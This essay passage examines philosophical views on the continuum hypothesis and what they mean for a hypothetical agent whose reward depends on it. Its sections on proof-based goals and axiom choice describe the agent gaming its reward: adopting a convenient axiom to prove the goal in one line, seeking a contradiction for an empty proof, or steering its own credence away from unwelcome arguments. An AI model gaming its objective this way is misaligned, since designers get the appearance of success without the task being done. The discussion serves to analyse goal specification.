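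ZFC leaves some questions in learning theory open, but the following two results do not apply directly to real machines. *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, describes a learning task that has a successful learner if there are ℵ1 real numbers but not if there are enormously many, so ZFC cannot determine whether one exists. But a learner here is any function on samples of real numbers, whether or not a program could compute it. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) is about learning from positive examples alone. Some of the domains it considers are larger than any set obtained from the real numbers by taking the set of all subsets finitely many times, and no machine will ever be trained on them.

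### One universe, with an answer to find

Gödel believed in a single universe of sets, in which the continuum hypothesis is either true or false. On his view, independence shows only that our list of axioms is too short. The agent that wants the hypothesis to be true is then in the same position as the one that wanted Goldbach's conjecture to be true. Its expected utility equals its credence in the hypothesis, whatever it does.

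The best evidence for this view is that the search for new axioms has partly succeeded. Gödel proposed axioms asserting that very large infinite sets exist, and expected them to settle the continuum hypothesis. Over the next thirty years, set theorists found that these axioms settle most of the known open questions about simpler sets of real numbers, and that forcing cannot change the answers. This left fewer unanswerable questions, as we would expect if people were discovering facts.

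But the large cardinal axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis. Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed that a small amount of forcing preserves large cardinals, and a small amount is enough to make the hypothesis true or false.

The agent might instead look for evidence in particular sets of real numbers. Every infinite closed set (one that contains all its limit points) is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. If large cardinals exist, the same is true of every infinite set that can be defined in a fairly explicit way. Donald Martin pointed out that this approach could refute the hypothesis, since a definable set of intermediate size would be a counterexample, but could never prove it. He also doubted that the results about definable sets are good evidence for the hypothesis, because such sets are untypical.

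W. Hugh Woodin looked for axioms that would make part of the universe of sets immune to forcing. Assuming large cardinals and an unproved conjecture, he showed that the continuum hypothesis is false under every such axiom for a certain part of the universe, one just rich enough to express the hypothesis. One of these axioms, known as (∗), implies that there are exactly ℵ2 real numbers. In 2021 David Asperó and Ralf Schindler proved that (∗) follows from a strong form of Martin's Maximum, which set theorists had studied since the 1980s for other reasons. Agreement between two independent lines of research is about the best evidence available on the continuum hypothesis.

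Woodin later proposed a different kind of axiom, which describes the universe as an enlarged version of L with room for all the known large cardinals. This axiom would make the continuum hypothesis true, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rival axiom with the same attractions would make it false. In 2024 Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke defined a new kind of large cardinal and showed that a central conjecture of Woodin's programme fails if such a cardinal can consistently exist above a certain older kind. Even among people who think there is one answer, the best arguments have favoured first one answer and then the other.

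### Many universes

In *The set-theoretic multiverse*, Hamkins (2011) argues that there are many universes of sets, all equally real, with different truths in each. He compares the continuum hypothesis to a light switch, because every universe has one extension in which it is true and another in which it is false. He regards the question as settled by what set theorists know about how to make the hypothesis true or false in these extensions. *Formalism 25* (2025) stresses that this is a realist view. Hamkins gives up only the assumption that the universe of sets is unique.

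On this view, the agent's goal is incomplete until somebody says which universe counts. If the hypothesis has to be true in every universe, the agent always gets 0. If one universe is enough, it always gets 1. If only the universe the agent is currently working in counts, it can satisfy the goal at once by switching to one where the hypothesis is true.

Hamkins's main argument is that a "dream solution" to the continuum hypothesis is no longer possible. In a dream solution, somebody states an obviously true principle about sets and proves that it settles the hypothesis. Set theorists have worked for decades in universes where the hypothesis holds and in universes where it fails, so they would stop finding the principle obvious once they learned that it ruled out one kind. *Is the dream solution to the continuum hypothesis attainable?* (2012) presents this argument separately.

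His test case is a principle that Chris Freiling proposed in 1986. Suppose a rule assigns to each real number x a countable set f(x) of real numbers. Suppose also that two darts hit the number line at x and y. Countable sets are negligibly small, so y should miss f(x), and by symmetry x should miss f(y). Freiling's axiom is only that, for every such rule, there are some x and y such that y is not in f(x) and x is not in f(y).

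The axiom is equivalent to the falsity of the continuum hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, we can order the real numbers so that each has only countably many before it. Let f(x) be the set containing x and everything before it. Then the earlier of any two numbers belongs to the other's set, so the axiom fails. Mathematicians did not accept the axiom as settling the hypothesis. They objected that the argument about darts assumes that certain strange sets have a well-defined area, an assumption they knew from experience can fail.

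Someone who believes in a single universe of sets can answer that familiarity proves little, because set theorists may only have studied many structures that resemble that universe. Geometers know curved spaces well, but this doesn't make the shape of physical space indefinite.

Another reply is that if every model of ZFC counts as a universe, then the arithmetical statement that ZFC is consistent also has no definite truth value, because it is false in some models. But the argument that such models exist assumes that ZFC is consistent. Hamkins accepts much of this. He doubts that "1, 2, 3 and so on" picks out a unique structure, and he expects that someone will eventually find a method like forcing for arithmetic. If he is right, the table above overstates the contrast between its two columns.

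A more cautious version counts only universes that forcing connects, all of which have the same whole numbers. Woodin objects that, if one of his conjectures is true, the truths common to all these universes could be worked out from truths about a small part of them, and he thinks any adequate notion of set must be richer than that. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) examines a theory of this kind, called MV, and finds that it gives the continuum hypothesis no definite answer on either of two readings. On the first, the hypothesis is true in some universes and false in others. On the second, MV describes the single global universe behind them, in which every set is countable, so the hypothesis cannot be stated.

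### No fact to find

The logician Solomon Feferman thought the continuum hypothesis is not a definite problem. He argued that the idea of an arbitrary set of real numbers is vague, and that nobody can sharpen it "without violating what it is supposed to be about". In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, Feferman (1997) called this a "gut feeling", but said it rested on the history of failed attempts to settle the hypothesis, the theorem of Lévy and Solovay, and doubts about Gödel's philosophy. Silver (2008), in *CH and mathematics*, quotes his later statement that the hypothesis is independent of "all remotely plausible axioms extending ZFC".

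Feferman also proposed a formal test of whether a sentence is definite. In classical logic, "A or not A" holds for every sentence A, but in intuitionistic logic it does not. Feferman's theory uses classical logic for sentences about the members of a given set, and intuitionistic logic for sentences about all sets. A sentence A counts as definite if the theory can prove "A or not A". Arithmetical sentences pass because the whole numbers form a set. In *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2016), Rathjen proved Feferman's conjecture that the continuum hypothesis fails this test. In *The scope of Feferman's semi-intuitionistic set theories and his second conjecture* (2019), he showed that many other statements fail it too.

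This result is precise, but it depends on which sets the theory contains. The version Feferman used has a set of all real numbers but does not assume a set of all sets of real numbers. If we add that set, "the continuum hypothesis or its negation" follows immediately. So the result is no reason for someone who thinks the sets of real numbers form a definite collection to change their mind.

If Feferman was right, the condition for the agent's reward is neither definitely met nor definitely unmet. The philosopher Hartry Field suggested in 2000 that a person who thinks a question has no definite answer should give the statement and its negation low credences that add up to less than 1. The agent's expected reward would then be low, but still the same for every action.

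### Which envelope to take

The agent with the envelopes can choose without deciding which view is right. Let q be its credence that the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value, and r its credence that the hypothesis is true if it has one. The Yes envelope pays only if there is a definite truth and it is "true", so

EU(Yes) = 100 × q × r, EU(No) = 100 × q × (1 − r), EU(Safe) = 90.

With q at 0.5, neither of the first two envelopes can be worth more than $50, even if Woodin's latest arguments completely convinced the agent that any definite answer must be "true". The agent should take the Safe envelope whenever q is below 0.9. With Goldbach's conjecture, only p mattered because the agent could set q very close to 1.

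The offer itself is some evidence that the question has an answer. If the agent is sure that the benefactor knows the answer and will pay accordingly, then an answer must exist, so q should rise to 1. q should change much less if the benefactor only believes he knows the answer.

### Goals about proofs and axioms

A designer might try to avoid these problems by rewarding the agent for a proof instead. If the agent's present axioms are ZFC and it has to prove the hypothesis from them, it can succeed only if ZFC is inconsistent, because Cohen's method turns any ZFC proof of the hypothesis into a ZFC proof of a contradiction. An agent that thinks ZFC has a one-in-a-million chance of being inconsistent can therefore pursue its goal by looking for a contradiction. If it found one, it could prove both the hypothesis and its negation, and it would be rewarded for a proof that gives no information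 about the real numbers.

Rewarding a proof from any axioms the agent accepts is worse, because the agent can adopt the hypothesis as an axiom and prove it in one line. Less obviously, it can adopt V = L, the axiom that every set is constructible, and then give Gödel's proof. The agent will never discover a mistake, since the new axiom is consistent if ZFC is and proves nothing new about any program. An agent that adopted a false axiom about Goldbach's conjecture might at least find a counterexample.

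The designer could also tell the agent to count the goal as fulfilled to the degree that it believes the hypothesis. If this credence is fixed at 0.4, every action scores 0.4, so the goal gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another. A logical inductor working from ZFC would converge to some probability strictly between 0 and 1, but different inductors may converge to different probabilities. If the agent can alter its own credence, it has a reason to avoid good arguments against the hypothesis and reread the ones in favour.

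### Choosing axioms on evidence

Mathematicians sometimes adopt new axioms, and this is legitimate. Suppose two agents know the same arguments, but one is rewarded if the continuum hypothesis is true and the other if it is false. If both choose axioms based on the evidence, they will choose the same ones. If the first adopts V = L, which implies the hypothesis, and the second adopts Freiling's axiom, which implies its negation, at least one of them has chosen its axiom because of its reward.

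An agent that wants the continuum hypothesis to be true, and not merely to have a proof, has no motive to adopt an axiom such as V = L just to get one. It can evaluate adopting V = L using its current credences. Adopting an axiom doesn't change which sets exist, so the agent's expected reward stays the same.

It is harder to say what counts as evidence for an axiom. Gödel suggested in 1947 that mathematicians might accept an axiom because it has many consequences that they can verify in other ways. Large cardinal axioms can gain some support this way, because they have arithmetical consequences that a program might refute. The continuum hypothesis and its negation have no new arithmetical consequences, so a calculation could never favour one over the other. The remaining evidence is how natural an axiom seems and how well it fits with the rest of set theory.

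According to *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory* (2025), most set theorists who are willing to talk of truth think that V = L is clearly false. The set theorist Keith Devlin wrote in 1981 that he tended to favour it, and put himself in "the majority of informed mathematicians, but the minority of set theorists". Hamkins says that many mathematicians find it obvious that a larger set must have more subsets, but set theorists almost never accept this as an axiom, because they know too many models in which it fails. He thinks they might accept it today if somebody had used it early on to solve a big problem. In *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (2024), he imagines a similar history for the continuum hypothesis, in which mathematicians needed it to make sense of infinitely small numbers in calculus.

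If the order of discovery has this much influence, two honest communities could settle on different axioms. The test with the two agents would not show which was right, because it can detect rigging but not an unlucky order of discovery.

Another worry is that a new axiom would change the question. A contributor to an email discussion, *Feferman on inherent vagueness of CH*, argued that if the continuum hypothesis is vague now, an axiom that settles it must give it a more definite sense, so we would be deluding ourselves to say we had answered the old question. Torkel Franzén, whom Maddy (1997) quotes from the same discussion, allowed that a convincing principle might still be found. He thought that people who call the hypothesis inherently vague are expressing a suspicion that none ever will be.

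Switching axioms sometimes clearly changes the question. In ZFC, the continuum hypothesis has two equivalent versions. Cantor's version says that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers, and the other says that there are ℵ1 real numbers. The axiom of determinacy, which concerns infinite games, contradicts the axiom of choice. Chan, in *Which infinity is bigger?*, describes how the sizes of infinite sets then form a two-dimensional map instead of a single line. Under determinacy, Cantor's version is true, but the other is false because the number of real numbers is no longer an aleph. An agent with a goal about the continuum hypothesis that switched to determinacy would have to decide which version it had wanted.

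### The Gödel sentence of a cleverer self

An agent's goal can also refer to its own axioms. One goal Armstrong excluded from the orthogonality thesis was for an agent to prove the Gödel sentence of a more intelligent version of itself, but he did not explain why this is out of reach.

The Gödel sentence of an axiom system states, in effect, that the system cannot prove that sentence. The system can prove that this sentence is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent. Let T be the agent's present axioms and T⁺ those of its more intelligent self, and suppose T⁺ includes everything in T. Then T⁺ can prove anything T can. If T⁺ is consistent, Gödel's second theorem implies that it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove its Gödel sentence either. The present agent, reasoning from T, therefore cannot prove that sentence.

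Becoming more intelligent doesn't help, because the goal changes too. Suppose the agent starts with Peano arithmetic and its more intelligent self would use ZFC. Once the agent adopts ZFC, it can prove the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, but it now wants to prove the Gödel sentence of a still more intelligent self, which might use ZFC plus a large cardinal axiom. If greater intelligence only means searching faster with the same axioms, the agent wants to prove its own Gödel sentence, and searching faster doesn't change what the axioms imply.

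The agent could keep strengthening its axioms by adding each system's consistency statement to get the next system, and continuing past all the finite stages. Alan Turing studied such sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He showed that every true sentence of the same form as Goldbach's conjecture becomes provable soon after the finite stages, if we describe the sequence suitably. But finding a suitable description amounts to already knowing that the sentence is true, much as an axiom stating the value of a Busy Beaver number contains the answer it is supposed to prove.

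The goal becomes achievable if it names a fixed system. An agent that wants to prove the Gödel sentence of ZFC can do so by accepting a large cardinal axiom, but this is risky because a program might one day derive a contradiction from the axiom. The agent could also succeed if its more intelligent self would be more cautious. For example, if the agent now uses ZFC but would trust only Peano arithmetic if it were more intelligent, it can already prove the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic.
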